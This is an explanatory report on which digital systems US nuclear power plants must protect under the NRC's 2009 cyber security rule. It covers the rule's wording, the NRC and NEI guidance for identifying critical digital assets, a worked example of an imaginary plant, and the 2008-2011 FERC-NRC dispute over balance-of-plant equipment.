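# Which digital systems must a nuclear facility protect? Scoping under the NRC cyber security rule

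## Nuclear facilities, their regulators and the path from rule to equipment list

Since 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear facilities, has required nuclear power plants to protect digital equipment against cyber attack. The requirement covers only devices that could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness if an attacker got control of them. The company that holds the operating license, which the NRC calls the licensee, must identify and list these devices, known as critical digital assets (CDAs). It must protect each CDA, keep records on it and answer to inspectors for it.

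The NRC's cyber security requirements apply mainly to power reactors. As of June 2024, research and test reactors and independent spent fuel storage sites had no such requirements, and a rule for fuel cycle facilities (the plants that process uranium and make it into fuel) was still in progress, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security*.

### What is in a plant

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The heat turns water into steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. Most equipment on the site runs this process, stops it safely, or keeps people from interfering with it.

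Only some of that equipment is digital. An older edition of the NRC's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* distinguishes analog systems, which follow hard-wired instructions, from digital systems, which follow software stored in memory. An attacker can rewrite software. Many plants have also linked their computers through site-wide networks, so an attacker can use one device to reach another.

The reactor's safety systems control the chain reaction, keep water around the fuel, and remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing after a shutdown. Digital devices in these systems can include sensors, the logic that triggers a shutdown, control room displays, and the test equipment that technicians plug into these. Many American reactors still use analog protection circuits, so the digital share varies considerably from plant to plant.

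The most demanding label for such equipment is "safety-related". The NRC's glossary entry *Safety-related* covers equipment and procedures that are relied on to keep working during and after a design-basis event, which is an accident or disturbance that the plant's designers had to plan for. The standard examples of their functions are shutting down the reactor and holding it in a safe condition. An NRC license renewal regulation, *§ 54.4 Scope*, also includes equipment that preserves the reactor coolant pressure boundary, meaning the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water.

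"Important to safety" is a looser term. It covers safety-related equipment and some other equipment, whose role the NRC describes in the 2024 backgrounder as "secondary functions". How much other equipment it covers is hard to determine. The phrase comes from the General Design Criteria, a set of minimum requirements for water-cooled reactors. In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that mirrors federal regulations, the NRC acknowledges that some of the definitions "need further amplification" and that it has yet to define some of the design requirements for important-to-safety equipment. This vagueness mattered a great deal in 2010, when the NRC used the category to bring power-generating equipment under its cyber rule.

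The rule also covers systems for security and emergency preparedness. Security systems include badge readers, cameras, intrusion alarms and the station where guards monitor them. Emergency preparedness depends on instruments and computers that estimate where a release would travel, and on the telephones and radios that connect the plant with state and county officials. Many of these are ordinary commercial products, and none controls the reactor. The NRC nevertheless chose to include emergency systems because a plant needs them to limit the consequences of sabotage. It gave this reason in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021), a notice denying an industry petition. The agency abbreviates the protected functions as SSEP, for safety, security and emergency preparedness.

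The equipment that turns steam into electricity is called the "balance of plant". It includes the turbine, the generator and the feedwater system, which pumps water back to be boiled again. Digital controllers are common in this equipment. A feedwater controller is not part of the reactor's safety systems, but if it sends too little water, the reactor may have to shut down quickly and rely on those systems. It is not obvious whether such a device belongs with the reactor or the power grid, and two federal regulators once had a claim to regulate it.

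Operating plants have isolated the computers that monitor and control safety systems from outside communications, according to the NRC's overview page, *Cybersecurity*. This stops many attacks, but it does not determine which systems belong on the equipment list, because malicious code can also arrive on a technician's laptop or in a vendor's update, and the attacker may be an employee.

### The attacker a plant must withstand

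The rules mainly aim to prevent radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a nuclear facility that could endanger the public through radiation. At a power reactor, the NRC is chiefly concerned with significant damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel.

Licensees have to defend only against the attacker described in the NRC's design basis threat. *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cyber Security Regulatory Framework*, a 2014 history written by contractors for the agency, describes the design basis threat as a profile of the adversary's type, composition and capabilities. Cyber attack is one of those capabilities. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the NRC's latest security proposal, describes the threat as centered on non-state actors.

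The NRC fixes the attacker in advance, so a licensee cannot leave a device off the list merely because an attack seems unlikely. It has to argue from what would happen if the device were attacked. The contractors compared this approach with the risk framework that federal agencies use for their own computers, in which managers weigh how likely an attack is and may decide to accept the risk. They found nothing in NRC regulations or guidance that provides for a licensee to consider likelihood, or for its managers to accept a cyber risk outside an emergency. The NRC has since loosened its position somewhat. A draft revision of its main guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), lists the likelihood of an adversary's success among the insights a program can draw on, but a low likelihood of attack is still not enough to exclude a device.

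### Who can require what

The NRC has the most direct power. It issues regulations after public comment, grants licenses, inspects plants and cites violations. When it cannot wait for a new regulation, it can issue an order, which binds the licensees that receive it and can change, suspend or revoke a license.

The NRC used orders after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Order EA-02-026, of February 25, 2002, required power plants to address certain cyber vulnerabilities, including access by modem. Order EA-03-086, of April 29, 2003, revised the design basis threat and, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, described characteristics of a cyber attack that owners had to protect against. In January 2007, the NRC incorporated the 2003 threat changes and further ones from 2006 into its regulations. The detailed cyber requirements in the two orders remain secret. NRC's *Establishing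 Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide for newer reactors, explains that the agency never put them in the public code because the information is too sensitive. The public can therefore read which functions a plant must protect, but only part of the threat it must protect them against.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate transmission and wholesale sale of electricity, and can make reliability standards mandatory for companies connected to the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes those standards and enforces them under FERC's oversight. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover cyber security. NERC's purpose is to keep power flowing. If a cyber attack forces a reactor to shut down and the shutdown goes smoothly, the public is safe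 from radiation, but the grid still loses a large power station. FERC claimed authority over the balance of plant because of this risk to the grid, and its claim ended with the NRC taking over the equipment that bears on radiological safety.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) is the industry's trade association and cannot impose requirements. It writes guidance for its members and submits it to the NRC. Much of the practical detail about which devices the rule covers has come from this guidance.

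### From the regulation to the list

The NRC history notes that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licenses and orders. Most of the documents licensees use day to day don't fall into any of these categories.

The top-level requirement is section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* gives in full. This short regulation names the functions that need protection and the effects an attack must not have, and it leaves the licensee to analyze its systems and "identify those assets that must be protected". It does not list devices or use the phrase "critical digital asset", which the agency introduced with its guidance, as the NRC's *Final Regulatory Guide* (2010) shows.

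That guidance is Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC first published in January 2010. A regulatory guide describes a method that the NRC's staff will accept. Licensees may use another method, but they must then persuade the NRC that it is good enough.

Licensees can instead use NEI's documents, which the NRC has already reviewed. NEI 08-09 helps a licensee write its cyber security plan, NEI 10-04 helps it identify systems and assets, and NEI 13-10 helps it decide how much protection each listed asset needs. In a June 2012 letter, the NRC found NEI 10-04 acceptable with two exceptions, which the NRC draft of 2022 sets out. The document had wrongly excluded computers belonging to licensees' security programs, and a passage on support equipment could have led readers to leave out digital test and maintenance equipment for safety systems.

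The licensee then writes a cyber security plan for its site and submits it to the NRC for approval. Once approved, the plan becomes part of the facility's license, and the licensee must follow the methods it committed to in the plan, even those that were voluntary under NRC guidance. Under a separate procedure, the licensee can later change the plan without prior approval as long as the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness.

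The equipment list comes below all of this in the hierarchy. The NRC approves the licensee's method in advance and checks the result later. Licensees need not submit their site-specific analyses or working procedures for approval, but inspectors may examine them.

The 2022 draft calls for a team with expertise in digital systems, plant operations and engineering, physical security and emergency preparedness. The team must be able to trace a weakness in one device through the plant's systems to its effect on an SSEP function. Team members first identify critical systems, which are the plant systems that perform, support or give access to such a function, and then search those systems for CDAs. They also walk through the plant to check the paperwork against what is installed and connected.

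### How the boundary can move while the rule stands still

The regulation sets a required outcome but not a method, so the equipment list depends heavily on how the rule is interpreted and applied. Commissioners can announce how they interpret a term, as they did for the balance of plant in 2010. NRC staff can revise a guide or accept a new NEI document. A licensee can redo its analysis with the newer method and arrive at a different list for the same equipment.

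Section 73.54 has hardly changed through all of this. The eCFR records one amendment between 2009 and July 2026, made in November 2015 when the NRC introduced its rule on reporting cyber events. The guide changed considerably. Revision 1, which the NRC announced in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), added references to industry guidance on identifying CDAs in safety-related, important-to-safety, balance-of-plant and emergency equipment. The NRC found that this was not a "backfit", meaning a new or changed requirement imposed on an existing plant, which the agency normally has to justify. This is why guidance is quicker to change than a regulation. But someone who read only the regulation would have little idea which systems are currently in scope.

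The regulation may soon change. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would let applicants for new reactors choose between section 73.54 and a newer, consequence-based rule. It would also remove an outdated opening paragraph from section 73.54 and change how licensees review their programs, without changing which functions must be protected. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final version as scheduled for January 11, 2027.

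### Too short or too long

If a facility's list omits a device that needs protection, an attacker may be able to use that device to reach a better-protected one. For example, a well-protected device may connect once a month to an unprotected maintenance computer. That computer is then an attack pathway, a route through one asset to another. For this reason, the NRC holds that a device can fall within the rule even if its failure could never damage the core directly.

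Applied without limit, though, that reasoning covers almost any digital device with a connection. Each added device needs an assessment, records and upkeep, which takes specialists' time away from the equipment that could contribute to an accident. Licensees also had a reason to list too many devices, because omitting one that belonged on the list could bring a violation, while including an unnecessary one took only extra time and money. The NRC acknowledged in 2021 that many licensees had been conservative and that the number of CDAs had far exceeded its own estimates. It called this "an implementation issue" and proposed better guidance as the remedy. That description is fair in that the rule's text does not require licensees to list every device, but the same rule gave them the incentive to include doubtful ones.

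A more precise test can also create problems. Dale Peterson's *Nuclear Industry Cyber Security Regulation 5.71* (2010), a commentary on the NRC's first guide, reports that many utilities disconnected systems to avoid listing them under NERC's standards of the time. Under those standards, whether a device counted could depend on whether it used a routable network, one whose messages can pass to other networks. Disconnecting a system may well make it safer, but the system can still do damage if someone reaches it by another route, and it is no longer listed. Peterson thought the NRC's approach closed that loophole, though he doubted that its flowcharts for identifying assets were any clearer than NERC's text.

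## How the 2009 rule defines what must be protected

Three provisions of section 73.54 determine which digital equipment a power plant must protect. Paragraph (a)(1) lists the functions that bring a computer system under the rule. Paragraph (a)(2) lists the effects of an attack that the licensee must prevent. Paragraph (b)(1) requires the licensee to analyze its equipment and identify the devices that need protection.

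### The functions in paragraph (a)(1)

In paragraph (a)(1), the NRC requires licensees to protect the digital systems and networks "associated with":

- functions that are safety-related or important to safety;
- security functions;
- emergency preparedness, including communication with people off the site; and
- equipment that supports any of these functions, if compromising it would adversely impact them.

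The first three items are functions, meaning jobs that the plant must be able to do, and the fourth is equipment. An example of such equipment is the air conditioning controller for a room full of reactor protection electronics. It reads no reactor sensor and cannot trigger a shutdown, but the electronics may fail if the room gets too hot. The controller is in scope only if losing it would harm the protection function.

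Only the support category includes this kind of test. For the other three, a system need only be "associated with" the function, a phrase the rule does not define. A database of spare parts for the emergency diesel generators is associated with a safety function in the ordinary sense, even though corrupting it would not directly stop a generator.

### The harms in paragraph (a)(2)

Paragraph (a)(2) covers attacks that harm the integrity or confidentiality of data and software, deny access, or disturb the operation of equipment. Altering the pressure at which a protection system shuts down the reactor harms integrity. Copying a badge server's records of who may enter which area harms confidentiality, even though it changes nothing on the server. Locking operators out of a display denies access, and making a pump run at the wrong speed disturbs operation.

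Paragraph (a)(2) lists only harms to data, systems and equipment. It does not mention reactor damage, a release of radiation or even the SSEP functions. Nearly any successful attack on nearly any device would cause one of the listed harms, so the paragraph on its own excludes very little.

The NRC has nevertheless treated paragraph (a)(2) as a filter. Its 2021 notice cites the paragraph for the position that the rule covers "only those digital assets that could adversely impact SSEP functions". That position is sensible, but the wording of (a)(2) does not quite support it. The reference to an adverse impact on SSEP functions comes from the support category in (a)(1), so the NRC is in effect applying that category's test to every device.

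### The licensee's analysis in paragraph (b)(1)

Paragraph (a) covers systems and networks. Paragraph (b)(1) requires the licensee to identify the smaller units, called assets, that it must protect to satisfy paragraph (a). The NRC relies on this step to limit the rule's scope. It accepts that systems associated with SSEP functions may contain "hundreds and possibly thousands of digital assets", but does not expect all of them to need protection. The agency left the selection to licensees because they are well placed to judge what each device does at their own site. For the same reason, neither the rule nor the NRC's guide lists specific devices.

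The length of the equipment list therefore depends on which phrase a licensee applies. Suppose a plant's emergency response center has 40 digital devices, including telephones, printers, wall displays and the computer that estimates radiation doses. All 40 go on the list if the test is "associated with", but perhaps 12 do if the test is whether compromising the device would adversely impact the emergency response. The shorter list takes more analysis because the licensee must be able to justify leaving out each of the other 28. It must also keep the supporting records until the NRC terminates its license.

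"Adversely impact" is not a precise test either. The rule does not specify how large the impact must be or how soon it must follow, and the NRC counts indirect effects as well as direct ones. The rule refers to compromises that *would* adversely impact a function, while the NRC's 2010 guide defines critical digital assets as those that *could*. An engineer can often show that a failed printer would not disrupt an emergency response, but showing that it could not is much harder.

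### From the 2006 proposal to the 2009 text

The NRC first proposed these requirements on October 26, 2006, as paragraph (m) of section 73.55, its regulation on physical protection at power reactors. Under paragraph (m)(1), licensees would have had to protect any computer system whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. Paragraph (m)(2) would have required them to assess and manage cyber risks systematically. One commenter objected that the term "protected computer system" was unclear, and the NRC responded in the final rule of March 27, 2009, with the more detailed list now in (a)(1).

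| | 2006 proposal, section 73.55(m) | 2009 rule, section 73.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the regulations | A paragraph of the physical protection regulation | A separate section, though the cyber program remains part of physical protection |
| What the licensee protects | Computer systems | Digital computer and communication systems and networks |
| What they must not harm | "SSEP" | "SSEP functions" |
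| What brings a system in | Its compromise would adversely impact SSEP | It is associated with an SSEP function, or it is a support system whose compromise would adversely impact one |

The NRC said it created a separate section because a cyber program needs technical expertise that security personnel may not have, and because a stand-alone section would be easier to extend to other kinds of facilities later.

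Adding the word "functions" made the rule easier to apply. An engineer can trace whether a device helps to shut down the reactor or open a gate, but it is hard to know what would count as an impact on "safety" in general. The change in the last row of the table matters more. The 2006 text applied a single test of consequence to every computer system, while the 2009 text applies that test only to support systems.

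The NRC maintains that the final wording clarified the proposal without significantly changing its requirements, and that a second round of public comment was therefore unnecessary. The industry later disputed this in a petition. The two versions cover much the same equipment under the NRC's reading, in which every listed asset must be capable of harming a function. If "associated with" is read literally, the 2009 version covers more, and a licensee who wanted to be sure of passing an inspection had good reason to read it that way.

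### Regulatory Guide 5.71: finding the critical systems

Plants already had some experience with cyber assessments. The NRC had sponsored a self-assessment method and published it in 2004, and NEI had used it to write an interim program that the NRC accepted in 2005. However, the 2004 method was not an acceptable way to comply with the new rule. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), the first edition of Regulatory Guide 5.71, set out a fuller procedure.

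The procedure starts with whole systems because a typical plant has hundreds of them, and a single device is difficult to judge without knowing what its system does. The cyber security team first identifies the systems that have a role in SSEP functions and those that support such systems. It can draw on the plant's safety analysis report, operating limits, maintenance records and probabilistic risk assessment, which models how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. The team also needs the authority to reach its conclusions free of operational constraints such as cost.

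The team then does a consequence analysis to determine what would happen to the SSEP functions if each system failed or an attacker compromised it, where "compromise" means a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. To find the worst case, the team ignores existing measures that would reduce the harm. For support systems with no direct role in an SSEP function, the team does a dependency analysis to determine whether the loss of, say, electrical power or cooling could affect a protected function.

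A system is critical if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Does it perform an SSEP function, or does the plant rely on it for one?
2. Does it affect an SSEP function, or affect a critical system or CDA that performs one?
3. Does it provide a pathway to a critical system or CDA that an attacker could use to harm an SSEP function?
4. Does it support a critical system or CDA?
5. Does it protect any of the above from cyber attack?

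The Union of Concerned Scientists described the guide's flowchart in the same way, saying that a system is critical if the answer to any question is yes and non-critical otherwise.

A critical system does not have to be digital. A reactor protection system is critical even if the plant still uses analog protection circuits, but those circuits contain nothing for a cyber program to protect. The team has to examine the components of each system to find out which ones are digital.

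### From critical systems to critical digital assets

The team then asks essentially the same five questions about individual digital devices. A device can be a CDA without being part of a critical system if it protects or connects to one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined connections broadly. A direct connection can run through a chain of wired or wireless links. Devices separated by an air gap, with no network link between them, can still be indirectly connected if people carry data from one to the other on a thumb drive or floppy disk.

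For the same reason, a device stays in scope even when it is isolated. The NRC accepted that a standalone device is much harder to attack from outside the plant, but infected media or diagnostic equipment can still reach it. Someone may also plug in an off-the-shelf accessory with a wireless link, perhaps without realizing it has one. The guide therefore asks licensees to protect standalone systems as diligently as connected ones.

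The questions are also recursive. Most of them refer to CDAs, so adding a device to the list gives the team more connections to trace. For example, a laptop that loads the settings for a processor that can shut down the reactor is a CDA. A server supplies the laptop's software, a firewall protects the server, and an administrator configures the firewall from a workstation. Each device supports, protects or provides a pathway to the one before it.

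The questions set no limit on the length of such a chain. For a whole support system, the team can stop the chain by using the dependency analysis to show that losing the system would not harm an SSEP function. For an individual device, though, the answer to question 4 is yes if the device supports a critical system or CDA, whether or not the support matters. A licensee could still stop the chain by relying on the regulation, whose support category does require an adverse impact, but it would have to defend that decision to an inspector.

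For each CDA, the team records what the device does, which critical system it belongs to and what could happen if it were compromised. The team then inspects the installation, starting at the device and tracing every communication link to its end. It also checks power, ventilation and fire suppression. If following a cable on foot is impractical, the team can test the connection electronically. The inspection can lengthen the list because it may reveal connections that the drawings do not show.

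### NEI 10-04: the industry's screening questions

The NRC accepted Revision 2 of NEI 10-04, the industry's procedure, on July 27, 2012. *Cyber Security Evaluation of II&C Technologies* (Thomas, Thow and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the industry and the NRC had agreed on seven interim milestones for putting the rule into practice, the second of which was to identify critical systems and CDAs. The deadline was December 31, 2012, so licensees had only about five months to use the accepted version.

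NEI 10-04 relies on a plant's existing licensing documents to establish which functions are important to safety. It also gives six questions for finding the critical systems in this loosely defined category, which the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2017) reproduces. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Could the failure of this non-safety-related system harm any function covered by the three earlier questions on safety systems?
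2. Is it part of the main means of controlling a disturbance that threatens a barrier against the release of radioactive material, or that assumes such a barrier has failed?
3. Has operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment shown that its function is significant to public health?
4. Does it give operators real-time or near-real-time information that they need to run the plant safely during disturbances and accidents?
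5. Is it balance-of-plant equipment that could affect reactivity, directly or indirectly, and cause an unplanned shutdown or transient?
6. Does the plant need it to meet requirements for defense in depth and diversity, meaning layers of protection that do not all depend on the same equipment or method?

In question 5, "reactivity" refers to the state of the chain reaction, which determines whether the reactor's power rises or falls. A "transient" is a disturbance in the plant's operation. NEI added this question after the NRC classified some balance-of-plant equipment as important to safety.

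NEI 10-04 then has a separate test for devices. Gross (2020), in *Endorsement of NEI White Paper*, a later proposal to amend the document, sets out its wording. Without the 2020 amendment, a digital device is a CDA if it does any of the following:

- performs an SSEP function, or would adversely impact one if compromised;
- performs an important-to-safety function in the balance of plant, where a compromise would cause an unplanned reactor shutdown or transient;
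- performs a support function, such as power, ventilation or fire protection, where a compromise would adversely impact an SSEP function; or
- isolates, protects or monitors the network boundary around CDAs.

This test is somewhat narrower than the NRC's. Support equipment counts only if its compromise would adversely impact a function, which is closer to the regulation than question 4 in the NRC guide. The test also uses "would" instead of "could". It has no separate item for attack pathways, so a device that only provides a pathway to a CDA must qualify under the first item, by affecting a function, or under the last, by guarding the boundary. But the first item still covers any device that performs an SSEP function, however minor its part.

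### Six assets put through the procedure

The following inventory is for an imaginary plant with digital reactor protection. The results depend on the details given here, as they would at a real site.

| Asset | Role at the imaginary plant | What decides the result | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection processor | Reads sensors and triggers a shutdown | Performs a safety-related function | Yes |
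| Feedwater controller | Sets the flow of water returning to be boiled | Could cause an unplanned reactor shutdown | Yes |
| Turbine vibration monitor | Analyzes vibration data for maintenance planning | Affects no SSEP function and provides no pathway to one | No |
| Maintenance laptop | Loads settings into the protection processor | Provides a pathway to a CDA and supports it | Yes |
| Emergency fax machine | Sends notices to state and county officials | Performs offsite communications | Yes, but open to argument |
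| Badge-access server | Decides who can open which doors | Performs a security function | Yes |

The reactor protection system is critical under the first NRC question, and its processor is a critical digital asset (CDA) for the same reason. Backup channels that could still shut down the reactor do not change either classification, because the consequence analysis excludes existing measures.

**Feedwater controller.** The controller is not safety-related, but too little water can force a shutdown, so the answer to NEI's fifth question is yes.

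The answer is less obvious for equipment with a weaker effect. Gross reports that licensees disagreed about what "affecting reactivity" meant. Some counted only transients that changed the reactor's thermal power by more than 20 percent, while the most cautious counted any uncontrolled change. A controller that could shift power by 3 percent would be on one plant's list but not another's, although both used the same guide.

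**Turbine vibration monitor.** At this plant, the monitor is a program that takes data from a server on the business network. It cannot stop the turbine or send anything to the turbine's controls, and operators do not use it to make decisions. Thomas and colleagues assessed new plant technologies against the industry's cyber security program and concluded that this kind of monitoring would not be a CDA.

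Small changes would bring the monitor into scope. If it could trip the turbine and thereby force a reactor shutdown, it would qualify under NEI's fifth question. It could also be an attack pathway if it shared a network with the feedwater controller, even though its own function is harmless.

Technicians connect the maintenance laptop to the protection processor a few times a year and otherwise keep it in a locked cabinet. The laptop performs no SSEP function, but malicious code on it could alter the processor's settings, so the answer to the NRC's third and fourth questions is yes. The laptop also meets the first item in NEI's test, since compromising it would harm a safety function.

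Practice was less settled than this suggests. Thomas and colleagues expected planning software and many computer-based procedures to be left off the list as "tools", and compared them with a plant's measuring and test equipment. The NRC was stricter about test equipment that connects to safety systems, even temporarily, and this was one of its two exceptions to NEI 10-04. According to *NRC Review of NEI 10-04*, a letter from May 2022, the agency resolved the problem through a question-and-answer document dated March 2017, which is not public. The accepted industry guide had a known gap on this point for nearly five years.

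The emergency fax machine carries offsite communications, which the rule covers by name, so it satisfies the first question in both procedures. Staff could telephone the same officials if the machine failed, which is a good argument that its compromise would not harm the emergency response. However, the worst-case analysis in the 2010 guide does not count existing measures that reduce the harm.

In 2021 the NRC was more flexible, agreeing that some devices associated with SSEP functions may not need protection. Its example was a fax machine, whose status would depend on a site-specific analysis. A cautious licensee in 2012 would have listed the fax machine, which is the clearest case in the inventory where the "associated with" and "adversely impact" criteria lead to different results.

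An attacker who controls a badge-access server could let an intruder through a locked door or keep guards out. The server performs a security function, so the facility must protect it. The NRC's other exception to NEI 10-04 covered the section on security systems, so a licensee could not use that section to justify excluding the server.

### How the lists reached hundreds or thousands

Five of these six assets are on the list, and each represents many more. Suppose the protection system has four channels, each with one processor, six digital sensors and a display, for a total of 32 devices. The badge system might have two servers, three workstations and 50 door controllers, which adds 55. If the licensee also lists all 40 devices in the emergency response center, these three systems produce 127 CDAs. Listing only the 12 most important devices in the response center would reduce the total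 only to 99. The licensee still has to review its other systems and the laptops, firewalls and servers that support them.

When the industry wrote the template for cyber security plans, it expected "small handfuls" of digital assets to need a cyber security assessment, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). Plants went on to identify "many hundreds if not thousands" of critical digital assets (CDAs). NEI published these figures while arguing for a lighter process, and it gave a range instead of counts for named plants.

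NEI adds that some plants with these long lists have no digital safety-related systems. At those plants, every CDA must come from the other parts of the rule: important-to-safety equipment, security, emergency preparedness, and the devices that support or connect to them. Replacing analog protection circuits with digital ones would lengthen the lists further, but they were already long without that change.

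Rowland, Sladek and colleagues argue in *Application of a Simplified Process to Identify and Manage Sensitive Digital Assets* that scoping should start with a plant's functions rather than its devices, because a limited number of functions can be carried out by an immense number of systems and assets. They would assign each function a level of protection based on the harm that could result from losing or corrupting it, then apply that level to the devices involved. A licensee would not have to assess each device from scratch, and a minor device would no longer start with the same requirements as a reactor protection processor. The licensee would still have to inventory the devices that perform or support each function and decide how far to follow the connections between them.

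## The dispute over power-generating equipment, 2008 to 2011

NEI's fifth screening question, the reason the feedwater controller is on the imaginary plant's list, has no counterpart in the text of section 73.54. It came out of a dispute over who should regulate the cyber security of a nuclear plant's power-generating equipment. The dispute began when NRC staff pointed out that this equipment might not be covered by any cyber security regulation.

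### The exemption in the grid standards

In January 2008, FERC approved eight of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which required owners of power stations, among others, to identify and protect their critical cyber assets. Each standard exempted "facilities regulated by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission".

On April 8, 2008, NRC staff told a joint public meeting of the two commissions that the NRC's proposed cyber rule would not cover "power continuity systems". These systems keep the electricity flowing but have no direct connection with reactor safety, security or emergency response. If the exemption covered the whole plant, no mandatory cyber requirements would apply to them.

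FERC proposed a remedy on September 18, 2008. Its *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) argued that the exemption, on its plain meaning, had only ever applied to the parts of a plant that the NRC regulated, so the CIP standards already covered the rest. For example, the generator seemed to belong under the CIP standards, and the motors that move the reactor's control rods under the NRC. FERC also said it did not intend both agencies to regulate the same piece of equipment.

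FERC's proposal used "facilities" to mean individual parts of a plant, but the Atomic Energy Act and the nuclear industry use "facility" for the entire plant, including its cooling towers and switchyard. NRC staff warned that, under the broader meaning, FERC's clarification could exempt everything and leave the gap open. FERC therefore switched to the NRC's phrase for the parts of a plant, "structures, systems and components".

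FERC also adopted the NRC's definition of balance of plant as everything in a complete plant outside the "nuclear steam supply system", which consists of the reactor core, its coolant system and related systems such as emergency core cooling. This definition sorts equipment by its place in the plant rather than its importance to safety. Emergency diesel generators, for example, are not among the systems named as part of the nuclear steam supply system, but a plant relies on them to power safety equipment when the grid fails. Much of the later argument treated "balance of plant" and "not related to safety" as equivalent, although they are not quite the same.

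### Did the NRC already cover the whole plant?

Twenty-three organizations commented on the proposal, 17 of which owned or operated nuclear plants. NERC and the NRC's staff supported FERC. NEI and the plant owners opposed it, arguing that the NRC's authority already covered every system that might need cyber protection. FERC answered them in Order 706-B, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2009), which it issued on March 19, eight days before the NRC published its cyber rule.

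NEI relied partly on the industry's interim cyber program, NEI 04-04, which covered generating equipment as well as safety systems. Every nuclear plant had implemented it by May 1, 2008. NEI conceded that the industry had imposed the program on itself, but argued that the NRC could enforce it because the agency's inspection manual allows inspectors to find a deficiency when a licensee fails to meet its own standard. Some owners added that their NEI membership contractually bound them to the program.

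FERC praised the program but gave it no legal weight, because Congress had required mandatory standards with penalties for non-compliance and a promise to a trade association did not meet that requirement. The NRC had endorsed NEI 04-04 as an acceptable method but had never ordered anyone to use it. NRC staff also rejected NEI's claim that the agency could enforce the program for equipment unrelated to safety, security or emergency preparedness.

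NEI had a better argument, based on the NRC's Maintenance Rule. The rule, which dates from 1991, requires licensees to monitor how well their maintenance works. It covers some equipment that is not safety-related, including equipment whose failure could cause a scram (a sudden reactor shutdown) or set off a safety system. NEI argued that this described nearly all of the balance of plant, since a failed turbine or feedwater pump can force a shutdown. It said there were "few, if any" systems at a typical plant that served only to keep the power on. Ameren, a plant owner, said it found no system that could affect the grid and was not already under NRC cyber regulation.

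FERC replied by citing the history of the Maintenance Rule. In 1991, the NRC had considered applying that rule to the whole balance of plant but decided against it, partly because commenters objected that many of the systems had "no nexus to public health and safety". FERC reasoned that the NRC therefore knew how to include all of this equipment, and it likewise read the support category in the new cyber rule as covering only a subset of the balance of plant.

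FERC was right about the law as it stood in March 2009. The NRC's own staff said they lacked the authority that the industry was trying to give them, and an agency is unlikely to enforce a requirement that it denies having. But NEI was right about the engineering, because much of the equipment that generates electricity can also force a reactor to shut down. Any division between the two functions would therefore split many systems. The NRC later settled the dispute on this basis.

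### Where to draw the line

FERC had asked whether a clear line existed between equipment for safety, security or emergency response and the rest of the balance of plant. NEI and Exelon, a plant owner, said one did. Licensees had already assessed their digital assets under NEI 04-04 and knew which were significant for nuclear safety and which mattered for continuity of power. Exelon added that the line would fall in different places at different plants because their designs differ. Both argued that the line made no difference to the outcome, because the NRC regulated the equipment on both sides.

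Other companies said that no one could draw such a line. FirstEnergy argued that much of the balance of plant affects safety or emergency response indirectly, and that splitting it between two cyber security regimes would be technically difficult and possibly unsafe. Ontario's grid operator and Hydro One said that a nuclear plant is one interconnected system that cannot be divided cleanly for technical or procedural purposes. Canada had avoided the problem by giving its nuclear regulator authority over the whole plant.

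The industry's practical objection was to having two sets of rules for one plant. NEI and the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), which represents investor-owned electric companies, expected overlapping or contradictory requirements, duplicate inspections and records, and two sets of training for the same workers. In a feedwater control system, for example, the processor might fall under the NRC because a wrong command could shut down the reactor, while a server that stores the system's operating data might fall under NERC. The same technicians would maintain both under different rules for passwords, software updates and record-keeping, and a change to one device could require approval under both programs.

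FERC called these burdens speculative. No commenter had identified a CIP requirement that conflicted with the NRC's rule, and a licensee could write a single operating manual that satisfied both. FERC would not leave critical equipment without mandatory oversight just to save paperwork. Its reasoning answers the complaint about contradictions but is less convincing on duplication, since two consistent sets of rules can still mean two inspections.

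Order 706-B went further than FERC's proposal, which was to apply the CIP standards to whatever equipment the NRC did not regulate. Under that proposal, someone would have had to determine which equipment that was. The order instead applied the standards to all balance-of-plant equipment by default. A licensee that believed the NRC's cyber rule covered a particular system could ask NERC for an exception, and NERC would decide in consultation with the NRC. This closed the gap at once, because any system that nobody had classified now fell under NERC's standards unless the licensee could show that it should not.

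A licensee subject to the CIP standards still had to use the first standard, CIP-002-1, to identify which of its assets were critical, because not every device needed the full set of protections.

EEI also asked FERC for assurance that it would agree on a division of work with the NRC and that NERC would consult the industry on the exception process. FERC denied both requests on June 18, 2009, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2009). FERC and the NRC already had an agreement from 2004, and FERC considered any revision a matter between the two agencies. FERC also noted that NERC had held a public meeting on auditing nuclear plants a week earlier, and it expected NERC to allow more comment. After the order, licensees were still subject to a default rule, and the exception process did not yet exist.

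### Sorting the equipment by survey

NERC and the NRC signed a memorandum of understanding on December 30, 2009, and NERC gave FERC its plan for sorting the equipment three weeks later. It called the plan a "Bright-Line Test". FERC's *Order Addressing Compliance Filing and Approving Implementation Plan* (2010) sets out the steps:

1. NERC holds regional workshops and shows licensees a draft survey, which they adapt to their own plants.
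2. Each licensee has 30 days to identify all of its structures, systems and components that contain cyber assets.
3. NERC checks the answers, visiting plants if necessary.
4. NERC and the NRC use the results to decide which regulator's rules apply to each system.

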